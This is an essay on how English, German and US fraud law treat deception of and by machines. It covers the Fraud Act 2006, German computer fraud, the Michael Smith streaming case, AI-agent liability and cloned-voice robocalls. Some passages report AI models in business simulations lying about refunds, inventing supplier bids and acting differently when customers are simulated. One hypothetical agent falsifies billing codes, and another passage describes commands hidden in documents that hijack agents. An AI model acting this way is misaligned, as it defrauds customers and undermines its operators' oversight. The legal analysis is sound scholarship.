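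The Commission therefore recommended a general offence of fraud and a separate, theft-like offence of obtaining services dishonestly. When it consulted on the idea of a theft-like offence, only one of 28 responses was opposed. The civil liberties group Liberty thought the existing law was adequate because the cheat had nearly always deceived a human being somewhere. The Commission replied that this was no longer true.

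### The Fraud Act 2006

The government adopted most of this plan. Scotland (2004), then a Home Office minister, described the "current loophole" over machines to the House of Lords and proposed the services offence to close it. The Fraud Act 2006 contains that offence, and its general fraud offence covers machines as well. To prove fraud by false representation, a prosecutor must show that the defendant:

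1. made a representation that was untrue or misleading, knowing that it was or might be;
2. did so dishonestly;
3. intended to make a gain, or to cause somebody a loss or the risk of one, in money or other property.

Fraud no longer requires anyone to believe the false statement, and nobody has to lose anything, as Collins (2026) points out in *The industrialisation of fraud*. The offence is complete once the defendant makes the statement with the required intent.

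That left the question of whether a person can make a representation to a machine. The Law Commission had doubted it, but thought it mattered little because its services offence would cover most cases. The government settled the question anyway, reasoning that it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently because only software receives it. Under section 2(5), a representation counts as made if someone submits it to a "system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", even if no person handles it. This covers typing a stolen card's PIN into a shop terminal.

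Civil courts reached a similar result without a statute. A company called Fleetpro ordered 217 cars from Renault at a discount meant for members of a pilots' union and their families, and the orders went into Renault's computer system. Pinsent Masons' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that the judge thought a lie told to a machine can amount to deceit. The judge reasoned that the machine acted for Renault and would have handled the orders differently if given the correct information. Renault still lost, because it had profited from the sales.

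### Germany's separate offence

German law defines ordinary fraud, in section 263 of the Criminal Code, much as English law used to define deception. The defendant must mislead a person, who then makes a decision that costs money. A computer cannot be mistaken in this sense, so in 1986 the West German parliament added section 263a on computer fraud and left section 263 as it was. Under the new section, it is a crime to cause somebody a financial loss, for unlawful gain, by influencing the result of data processing in one of four ways:

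- setting up a program incorrectly
- using incorrect or incomplete data
- using data without authorisation
- influencing the processing in some other unauthorised way

The third item caused most of the arguments. Read literally, it could cover a customer who withdraws money from a cash machine with her own card after her account is empty. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that it does not cover her. The court asked whether the same conduct would have deceived a bank clerk who checked only what the machine checks. Someone with a forged card would deceive that clerk, but a customer with her own card and PIN would not.

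Parliament created the offence for cases where no human being had been deceived, so it is odd that the courts interpret it by imagining a deceived person. They have a good reason, which is to stop computer fraud from covering every breach of a bank's terms. The English commission had a similar worry about the typewriter.

### Rewriting the offence or adding one

| | England: fraud by false representation | Germany: computer fraud |
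|---|---|---|
| What the defendant must do | Make a false representation, to a person or a system | Influence data processing in one of the four ways |
| Must somebody lose money? | No | Yes, though an attempt is also a crime |
| Does it cover a trick without a false statement? | No, though other offences may | Often |
| Does it matter whether a person or a machine handled the transaction? | No | Yes, because ordinary fraud covers people |
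| Maximum sentence | 10 years | 5 years, or 10 in especially serious cases |

The English offence is broader than the German one in that it punishes a lie even if it fails. But the German offence covers more methods, including rigging a program without telling the machine anything false. An English prosecutor would need another charge for that, perhaps under the services offence or the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

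The English version is clearer. German prosecutors have to know whether a person or a machine processed a payment in order to choose the charge, and inside a bank that can be impossible to find out. The Federal Court of Justice has had to let judges convict a defendant of "fraud or computer fraud" when the evidence does not show which it was. Computer fraud can also be hard to distinguish from theft. In 2013 a court in Hamm considered the case of a man who had scanned the barcode of a cheaper newspaper to pay for a magazine at a self-service till. It decided that he had committed theft, because the till had only registered a price and had not handed anything over.

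Prosecutors use both laws heavily. German police record tens of thousands of computer fraud cases a year. In England, the CPS instructs prosecutors in its guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*, to build the charge around the false representation. A review had found the Act to be working well ten years before the UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022), according to that assessment. Few reported cases seem to be decided on section 2(5) itself, probably because its wording leaves a defendant little to dispute. Neither law has made fraud rare. Collins puts it at about 37 per cent of all crime in England and Wales.

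Overall, rewriting the main offence has worked better, mainly because so many transactions now pass through both people and software. But the English reform also needed a parallel offence for people who take a service without saying anything false.

### Michael Smith's listeners

American federal law needed neither kind of reform. The wire fraud statute prohibits using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by false pretences. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing a decision, but that prosecutors need not prove that anyone relied on it.

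In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York used this law against Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), alleged that he had bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, uploaded them to services such as Spotify and Apple Music, and used automated accounts to play them billions of times. The listed artists had randomly generated names, such as Calm Baseball and Calorie Event. In a 2017 email, before he turned to AI, Smith calculated that 1,040 accounts could play 661,440 songs a day, earning about $1.2 million a year at half a cent per play.

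Streaming services divide a shared pool of royalties by each song's share of plays, so Smith took money from other musicians by using fake listeners. The indictment charged him with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, and alleged that he had obtained more than $10 million. Smith had claimed $12 million in an email. According to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, he pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carried up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64.

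On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Smith's lawyers argued that he should avoid prison because the scheme had little effect on real artists, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed.

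In the indictment, prosecutors accused Smith of lying to streaming services, royalty collectors and music distributors. Musicians lost the money, but he was not accused of lying to them. Some of his lies, such as the false account names and the plays themselves, reached only software. But he also repeatedly told distributors that he had not inflated his numbers, and his representatives assured a royalty collector that a human had written the songs. Because people were deceived too, prosecutors did not have to rely on the deception of a machine. Smith pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to rule on whether deceiving a machine counts as fraud.

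The Justice Department describes the case as its first over streaming fraud assisted by "super intelligence", but AI was not an element of the crime. Smith began with songs from a music publicist's catalogue, and false plays of those were fraud too. AI gave him enough songs to spread the false plays thinly, so that no single track attracted attention.

### When the machine is an AI agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its suppliers' emails and pay their invoices, and a stranger sends a false invoice. English fraud law covers lies sent to a system designed to respond to communications, which the agent plainly is, so the stranger commits fraud by sending the invoice, whether or not the agent pays. In Germany the invoice is incorrect data, so sending it is computer fraud if the agent pays and an attempt if it doesn't. If an employee approves the payment after reading the agent's summary,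 the German charge is probably ordinary fraud instead. In all these cases a person still lied with dishonest intent.

Neither law requires a court to decide whether the agent believed the invoice. The 1968 wording would have raised that question, and it would have been awkward to answer, because a defendant could no longer show that machines have no minds by pointing to something as simple as a parking meter.

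Fraud law is harder to apply to instructions than to lies. An AI agent may follow a command that somebody has hidden in a web page or document, but a bare command to send money is neither true nor false. An English prosecutor could argue that the command implies a false claim to come from someone entitled to give orders, since section 2(5) also covers anything that implies a representation. That argument is plausible, but it revives the kind of artificial reasoning that the House of Lords used in the card cases. The German offence fits better, because a hidden command looks like unauthorised influence on the processing. Even there, a defendant could argue that the same words would never have fooled a bank clerk. If the courts accepted that, the test they use to limit the offence would exclude the tricks that work only on machines.

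Someone who argues an AI agent into a generous discount without saying anything false should not be guilty of fraud in either country. Doing the same with a human salesperson would be bargaining, and a company that lets software negotiate can limit what the software may agree to.

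## Fraud when an AI agent does the deceiving

Fraud law in England and Germany can now handle cases where someone deceives a machine, but it has more trouble when a machine does the deceiving, as does American law. In December 2026 neither the United States nor Britain had an offence written for an AI agent that makes false statements nobody told it to make. Anyone who deliberately uses AI to deceive people still commits ordinary fraud in both countries.

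### What wire fraud requires

American prosecutors charge a great deal of online fraud under the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. 1343, which they also used against Michael Smith over his streaming scheme. They must prove four elements:

1. There was a scheme to defraud somebody of money or property.
2. The scheme relied on a material falsehood.
3. The defendant took part with intent to defraud.
4. The defendant sent an electronic message across state or national borders to carry out the scheme, or caused one to go out.

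The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. The scheme does not have to succeed. The Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that the defendant does not have to intend the victim to lose money, so a contractor who lies to win a job can be guilty even if he does the work well.

An AI agent can easily supply the falsehood and the message. A person who starts the agent and can foresee that it will send emails has caused those emails to be sent. But the agent can't supply the intent, because the statute applies to "whoever" commits the offence, and federal law defines that word to cover people and organisations, which leaves out software.

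An AI agent's lack of a mind doesn't matter if a person uses it to lie. Someone who tells an agent to send false invoices to ten thousand companies has the intent that fraud requires, even if the agent picks the companies and writes every word. Federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. Lawyers call the intermediary an "innocent agent", and the classic example is a child whom an adult sends to steal. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, consider AI an ideal example of an innocent agent.

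An operator might ask an agent only for more sales, and the agent might make things up to get them. The operator wanted something lawful, and the agent cannot be a defendant. A prosecutor could point to a false statement, a message and a victim, but would have no defendant who intended to defraud.

### The hospital's invoices

Peterson and Nolette, in an article on the legal website Mondaq, imagine a hospital in financial trouble that uses an AI agent to sort its treatment records, assign billing codes and send invoices to the federal government. The agent is instructed to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months it determines that the hospital will not survive without more income, and it starts assigning false codes that increase what the government pays.

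They treat this as health care fraud, a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, but most of the elements of wire fraud are also present. The codes are false, and they are material because they determine the payment. The hospital presumably sends its invoices electronically, and it receives public money. The remaining element is intent, and whether a prosecutor can prove it depends on what the managers knew.

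A manager who discovers the false codes and lets the agent continue is in much the same position as one who told it to cheat. The original instruction to obey the law will not help him once he knows that the agent is breaking it.

Deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fraud can count as having it. The Supreme Court defined this "willful blindness" in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who sees income per patient jump for no medical reason and then cancels the audit that would explain it probably meets that test, but one who never thought to check does not. Some federal courts also let jurors infer intent to defraud from reckless indifference to the truth, which could cover an executive who certifies the invoices without caring whether they are true.

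Earlier warnings would be important evidence. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, compares two deaths. A California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, because there had been about 30 earlier incidents and she had ignored repeated advice to muzzle them. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. Murder can rest on conscious disregard of a danger to life, but wire fraud requires intent to defraud. A warning that would support a murder charge might therefore not be enough to prove fraud by the hospital.

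If no manager knew or suspected anything, the hospital is probably safe from a criminal charge too. Federal courts hold a company responsible for an employee's crime if the employee acted within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. As Peterson and Nolette point out, an appeals court held in 2009 that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". In a 1987 case against a bank, another appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew, but combining their knowledge does not create an intention that none of them had.

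Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil law in such cases, and in this one they would lose little by it. The False Claims Act, which also helps enforce the DNA screening policy, covers reckless disregard of the truth and doesn't require intent to defraud. Federal law also generally gives a hospital 60 days to return an overpayment after identifying it. Private customers have neither protection, so the gap in criminal law matters more to them.

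### Agents told to make money

The hospital's agent is imaginary, but researchers have seen real models make false statements in simulated businesses when told only to do well. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, trying to finish with as much money as possible. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees, and the published score is an average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

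Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The business magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 also lied to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer $3.50 and, after some deliberation, didn't send it.

If a human seller did that, it would matter when he decided to. The Supreme Court decided in 1896 that a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it. Someone who promises a refund honestly and then changes his mind has only broken a promise. Jurors usually have to guess which happened, but many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and that record may show when the plan changed. Peterson and Nolette worry that nobody will be able to examine an agent's decisions. They are right about the calculations inside the model, but its written reasoning may be better evidence than most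 human defendants leave behind, though a model's stated reasons do not always match what produced its behaviour.

Results vary by model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which also performed less well as a business. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting a lower price. When three models later competed against each other, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

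No real customer lost money in these tests, and the models may have known that. In slides from a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs acknowledges that models behave differently in simulations, and notes that Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason to skip a payment. The tests are good evidence that a goal of making money can be enough to make a model say false things, but poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real business.

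*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment in which AI "experts" sold treatments to AI consumers who could not judge what they needed, as happens with car repairs. The researchers varied the experts' stated objectives and the market's rules. In one version, experts with no stated objective, and those told to pursue their own interest, always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Prompting experts to care about the total benefit to both sides nearly eliminated this. So did a liability rule, which ended under-treatment and brought every consumer into the market. In the economics literature behind this design, a liability rule usually makes under-treatment impossible instead of punishing it later, so the result may show little about deterrence.

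Some of what AI agents say in negotiations would not be fraud even if a person said it. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. One agent's goals included minimising cost, the other's included maximising revenue, and neither had instructions about tactics. The agents consistently invented budget limits and cost constraints, though the paper does not report in how many sessions. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), a federal appeals court overturned wire fraud convictions because deceiving people about negotiating positions is not material deception. Inventing a budget limit is close to that kind of deception. A made-up price quote from a rival supplier is a false statement of fact, and a court would be more likely to treat it as fraud.

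### Proposed repairs

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should hold the people who design, deploy and use them to objective standards. They warn that rules based on intention could let people who act through AI escape liability. Under objective standards, a court could presume that people intended the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them liable even without fault (strict liability).

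Ayres and Balkin's main examples are defamation and copyright. To win a libel case, public figures must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. This rule keeps people from being frightened out of public debate, and Ayres and Balkin argue that a program needs no such protection. They compare a chatbot that makes up a damaging story to a defective product rather than to a malicious journalist.

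An objective standard for fraud would spare courts from deciding whether an AI agent lied or made a mistake, since the customer loses money either way. The standard is much better suited to compensating victims than to punishing offenders. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a criminal court may not tell jurors to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Negligence also seems a poor basis for a crime that carries 20 years in prison. Peterson and Nolette suggest that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes. They cite as a precedent the rule that makes company officers strictly liable for certain food and drug offences, but those offences are misdemeanours.

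Liability would also have to change how companies behave. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a simulation with GPT-4o agents, a seller earns $1 by selling a poor product honestly and $6 by passing it off as a good one. Penalties remove the advantage of lying only if they average more than $5 per lie, including the lies nobody catches. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and that act quickly and at large scale.

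Gervais and Nay think that the law can keep the concept of intent because it has never depended on seeing into anyone's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose after weighing five factors:

- how independently the agent acted
- whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles
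- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how far anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was

In a test of persistence, an agent had to build a small web server while dealing with faults introduced along the way. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal. That supports the idea that agents pursue goals, but persistence in building a server is very different from intent to deceive. The factor about explanation is also odd, because the lack of an explanation is not evidence of intent, though a court might reasonably put the burden of proof on the company that deployed an agent if nobody can explain what the agent did.

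Gervais and Nay do not want to convict software, and they would keep criminal law as a backstop. They would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy an agent, and for wilful blindness in a decision not to test it. They argue that companies will find it harder to say they didn't know as evidence accumulates that agents deceive. This is persuasive for a company that has seen its own agent deceive people, but weaker for one that has only read about other models, since one version may deceive people and the next may not. Recklessness about deployment also differs from intent to defraud, so their approach would work best with a new endangerment offence, which they also discuss.

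Mukherjee and Chang look for evidence of human fault in the system. They treat an agent's goals as a substitute for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a substitute for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care its makers took. A court would look at design records, risk scores and logs. In the hospital case, it would ask whether the agent's logs had flagged the codes as doubtful and whether anybody had built in a check.

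This is the most practical of the proposals, because lawyers can demand such records in a lawsuit. It is least convincing on intent, because "Maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law" is roughly what a hospital tells its human billing staff. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer who trains a system on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of it. A large model's training material describes nearly every kind of fraud, so under that principle its developer could almost never claim ignorance. Mukherjee and Chang accept that some unexpected behaviour will be hard to trace to any design choice, and under their framework there is no fault if a harm was truly unforeseeable.

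*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes acting earlier, as a complement to liability. It would impose legal duties on agents and require designers to build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when breaking them would benefit their users. The hospital's agent already had an instruction to obey the law, so the proposal depends on training methods that make agents obey reliably and on tests that can show whether they do.

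### Failure to prevent fraud

A change in British law partly avoids the problem of corporate intent. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it and the organisation had no reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The law firm WilmerHale's note *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains that prosecutors do not have to show that any senior person knew about the fraud. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

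Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf. An AI agent that answers customers seems to perform such a service, but it is almost certainly not a "person", which in British statutes means a human being or a body such as a company. Calling it an "agent" doesn't make it one in law, because a legal agent is also a person.

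Even if a court accepted software as an associated person, the software would still have to commit a fraud offence, and fraud requires dishonesty. The English test for dishonesty starts with what the defendant actually knew or believed. Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act covers false statements made to a machine, but it doesn't make a machine capable of dishonesty.

Buying the agent from an outside company would probably not change the answer. According to the government's guidance on the offence, a firm that only provides services *to* an organisation, such as an outside accountant, is not associated with it. The vendor would usually be in that position, and for the offence to apply it would also have to be dishonest.

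The results for a large company whose agent misleads customers to the company's benefit are roughly these:

| What the company's staff did | US wire fraud | UK failure to prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to lie | Staff and company guilty | Company guilty unless it had reasonable procedures |
| Found out and let it continue | Probably the same | Probably the same |
| Suspected, and avoided finding out | Possibly guilty, through wilful blindness | Possibly guilty, since knowing that a statement might be untrue can be enough |
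| Knew and suspected nothing | No crime | No crime |

A company that replaces its sales staff with software may therefore reduce its exposure to the offence, even if customers hear the same lies. WilmerHale's title points to the opposite risk, which is also real: employees can use AI to commit more fraud on the company's behalf. Parliament could close the gap by extending the offence to false statements made by an organisation's own automated systems, while keeping the defence of reasonable procedures. This would amount to Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. The objection about imprisoning people for negligence would not apply, because the only penalty is a fine on the company.

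### Executive Order 14409

The main American step on AI and fraud this year was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cybersecurity. The order creates no new offence, but Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise existing laws on identity documents, computer misuse and wire fraud (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

The priority is narrower than that list of statutes suggests. It applies to anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally, or who uses AI during such access to further another crime. Section 4 mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully. The priority doesn't cover a swindler who uses AI to write false advertisements without breaking into a computer, or the hospital, whose agent had permission to use its systems. Prosecutors can still charge either under the ordinary law if they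 can prove intent.

An executive order cannot create a federal crime, because only Congress can. This one also expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. In practice, it affects how prosecutors spend their time.

Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement* (2026) reports a later, broader step by the Justice Department, which announced the task force on 5 November. Its remit includes fraud by companies and individuals, in both civil and criminal cases. Civil cases may prove more useful against a company whose agent lied without instructions.

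### Invented identities

AI can also produce the name, face and life history of a person who does not exist. Federal identity theft law requires that the identification belong to a real person. The most serious version, section 1028A, adds two years in prison to the sentence for certain crimes, including wire fraud, if the defendant knowingly used a means of identification "of another person" without lawful authority.

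The Supreme Court read those words strictly in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). Ignacio Flores-Figueroa first gave his employer a false name and a Social Security number that belonged to nobody. Six years later he submitted papers with his real name and numbers that belonged to other people, which led prosecutors to charge him with aggravated identity theft. The Court held that they had to prove he knew the numbers belonged to somebody else.

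A fraudster who invents a customer entirely does not commit aggravated identity theft. Neither does one whose software happens to generate a real person's Social Security number, if he doesn't know the number is real. A common way to open false credit accounts is to combine an invented name with a real child's Social Security number, and a fraudster who does this is guilty if he knows the number is real. If an AI agent picked the number, it would be harder to prove what its user knew.

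The gap is small because the other charges remain. Lying to a bank about a customer who does not exist is still fraud, and producing a false government identity document is a crime whether or not the person named on it exists. Prosecutors lose only the extra two years. That seems right, since the extra punishment is for harm to the person whose identity the defendant used, and an invented person can't be harmed. The real person is therefore part of the injury rather than a proxy for it, in the terms used for images of children.

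The hospital's invoices contain real patients' details, but using a real person's details in a fraud is not always aggravated identity theft. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), prosecutors added that charge to a case of inflated bills to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, because the bills included a patient's Medicaid number. The Supreme Court rejected the charge because the fraud lay in how the defendant described the service, and the patient's identity was incidental to it.

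### Whether existing law is enough

Many officials think no new offences are needed. In April 2023 the heads of four federal agencies and offices declared that "existing legal authorities apply" to AI as they do to other practices. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, added that there was "no AI exemption" in the law. The joint statement carries less weight for criminal fraud, which requires intent, because it concerned discrimination and bias, where several laws do not require it.

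A better argument is that someone is nearly always behind the agent. Michael Smith was behind the songs and the false listeners. Somebody chooses the agent's goal, connects the agent to a bank account and receives the money, and that person usually hears when customers complain. An operator who started out innocent but ignored the complaints would then be acting knowingly. Civil law already holds companies liable for false statements that their human representatives make within their authority, and Gervais and Nay argue that courts can apply the same principle to software.

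The developer is also behind the agent, but is much harder to hold legally responsible. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise what they were, and a jury convicted three of its officers. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies but treated them like any other customer, and the government dropped its case four days into the trial. Most developers of general-purpose agents are like FedEx. A company that sells a sales agent designed to mislead buyers would be closer to Backpage.

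The argument from human involvement holds in most cases, including nearly all that prosecutors have brought so far. But it fails if the human behind the agent never learns of the lie. A customer who loses $3.50 may not complain, and if another agent handles complaints, no employee may ever read them. A company could arrange its work this way just to save money, so wilful blindness would be difficult to prove.

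Neither country appears to have had a public prosecution over a lie that an agent told unprompted. The easiest case to bring would be against a company whose staff had read the complaints and left the agent running.

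## Cloned voices and the law on artificial-voice calls

Fraud law is hard to apply when no person intended the lie, but the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 applies to any phone call it restricts for using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress had recorded sales pitches in mind, but the wording also covers AI voices without amendment. The Act is less useful against impersonation because it doesn't depend on whether the caller is lying.

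### What the 1991 Act requires

A caller who uses an artificial or prerecorded voice needs the recipient's "prior express consent", except in an emergency or under an exemption. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, writes the detailed rules:

- For an ordinary informational call, the FCC has long treated giving out a phone number as consent to calls at that number.
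- For advertising and telemarketing, the consent must be in writing, and the call must offer a way to opt out.
- Every message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it.
- Campaigns and other non-commercial callers can make three such calls to a home landline in any 30 days without consent. They have no similar allowance for cellphones.

The Act also restricts automatic dialling systems, but the Supreme Court read that term narrowly in 2021, so the voice rule now accounts for much of the Act's effect on calls. A recipient can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. The recipient does not have to prove that the call deceived anyone or cost them money.

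The ban on artificial-voice calls is a process-based rule that uses the artificial voice as a proxy for a nuisance. Congress found that people dislike automated calls "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". The Act's general ban doesn't depend on content, which also helped it in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court left that ban in force but struck down an exception for calls collecting government-backed debts, because the exception favoured one kind of speech. California's election laws, by contrast, singled out what people said about candidates.

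### The 2024 ruling

The Act doesn't define "artificial". In February 2024 the FCC interpreted the term in a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), concludes that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them" and that the Act has no exception for technology claimed to be as good as a live agent. The attorneys general of 26 states supported this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

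The ruling was easy to write because the Act applies when there is no human speaker, whereas the laws on abuse images and fraud require a person. But the Act also covers much harmless conduct. A dentist's AI receptionist needs consent to call a patient, just as a swindler with a cloned voice does. The FCC acknowledged that not all AI calls are deceptive or annoying, but said people can choose which ones to accept. That answer is reasonable for a rule usually enforced through lawsuits over unwanted calls, but it would be a poor one for a serious crime.

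### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid an associate to produce the recording with AI.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (2025), Kramer ordered the calls to about 25,000 numbers and had the caller ID show the phone number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party, without her permission. One of the companies involved had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening.

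The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false caller ID, not the voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans displaying a false number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongly obtain something of value. Kramer would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist.

The FCC also proposed a $2 million penalty against the telephone company, Lingo Telecom, over the number. Carriers have to vouch for the caller ID on calls they originate, and the FCC found that Lingo had given these calls the highest level of assurance without checking that the customer had a right to the number. Lingo settled for $1 million and a compliance plan. The FCC has since paid more attention to carriers, and Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, complains that some of them do too little to vet their customers. These checks work whether the voice on a call is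 real or artificial.

The 1991 Act has played only a small part. It would have applied even without the FCC's ruling, because the message was a recording and the Act also covers "prerecorded" voices. The League of Women Voters and three voters sued under it and the Voting Rights Act, and in 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case. But the three voters had received the call on home landlines, where the allowance for non-commercial calls gives a defendant a possible defense.

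### What the jury had to find

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with two crimes under state law. Neither had AI as an element.

| Charge | What prosecutors had to prove |
|---|---|
| Voter suppression (felony) | He knowingly tried to prevent or deter someone from voting, using fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious information |
| Impersonating a candidate (misdemeanour) | He falsely represented himself as a candidate, by his own conduct or somebody else's |

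Kramer admitted arranging the calls. He testified that he meant them as a warning about the dangers of AI, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Prosecutors said the message suggested that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

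The Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary, and Kramer's lawyers called it a meaningless straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply. Biden's supporters ran a write-in campaign, but he had not entered the primary and the recording never gave his name, so the lawyers also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate.

On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, 11 of each kind. Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show why. They may have believed that he wanted to raise an alarm rather than keep people at home, or doubted that the vote counted as an election or that Biden counted as a candidate. Any one of these views would have been enough to acquit him of some of the charges.

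The acquittal is some evidence that a crime requiring proof of purpose is hard to prove against someone with another explanation, but it doesn't mean that cloning a politician's voice is legal, and it doesn't bind other courts. A few months earlier, the judge in the civil case had written that there was little doubt the calls were designed to dissuade Democrats from voting. But that judge was deciding only whether the claims could go ahead, and did not need proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

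### *McLaughlin* and the FCC's reading

The FCC's view of AI voices became less authoritative a week after the verdict. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) was a dispute over unwanted faxes. During the case, the FCC decided that the Act's ban on fax advertisements does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge thought he had to follow that reading, because another federal statute, the Hobbs Act, sends challenges to FCC orders straight to the appeals courts.

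The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. A trial court hearing a private lawsuit must interpret the Act for itself, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect" but not having to follow it. A company that a customer sues over an AI call can now argue that the 2024 ruling was wrong, even though nobody challenged it at the time.

Courts have used this freedom mostly on text messages. The FCC treats texts as calls, but in July 2026 a federal appeals court held that they are not "telephone calls" in lawsuits over the do-not-call list (Manatt, *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*, 2026). A Georgia judge had reached a similar result in February by asking what the words meant in 1991, before text messages existed (Mondaq litigation tracker, 2026).

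The same method supports the FCC's position on AI. Speech synthesisers existed in 1991, and an ordinary person would have called their output an artificial voice. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit also described the term as including humanlike sound generated by artificial intelligence, though that case was about text messages and its outcome did not depend on the point. The law blog TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) advises companies that they still need consent.

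*McLaughlin* is a bigger threat to the rule that consent to sales calls must be in writing. Congress required only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the requirement that it be written. The Mondaq tracker reports that a federal court in Maryland has already rejected the FCC's requirement. If other courts follow, AI sales calls will still need consent, but a company could rely on consent the customer gave over the phone.

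No court appears to have directly decided whether an AI that holds a conversation uses an "artificial voice", but one may soon have to. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action in Texas that accuses a group of law firms of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

### AI callers that hold a conversation

The Act's wording covers an AI agent that calls someone and speaks first, even if it can answer questions, because its voice is artificial from the start. In 2020 the FCC ruled that the Act still applies when a human operator listens to the call and chooses which recorded clip to play next, and it relied on that reasoning in 2024.

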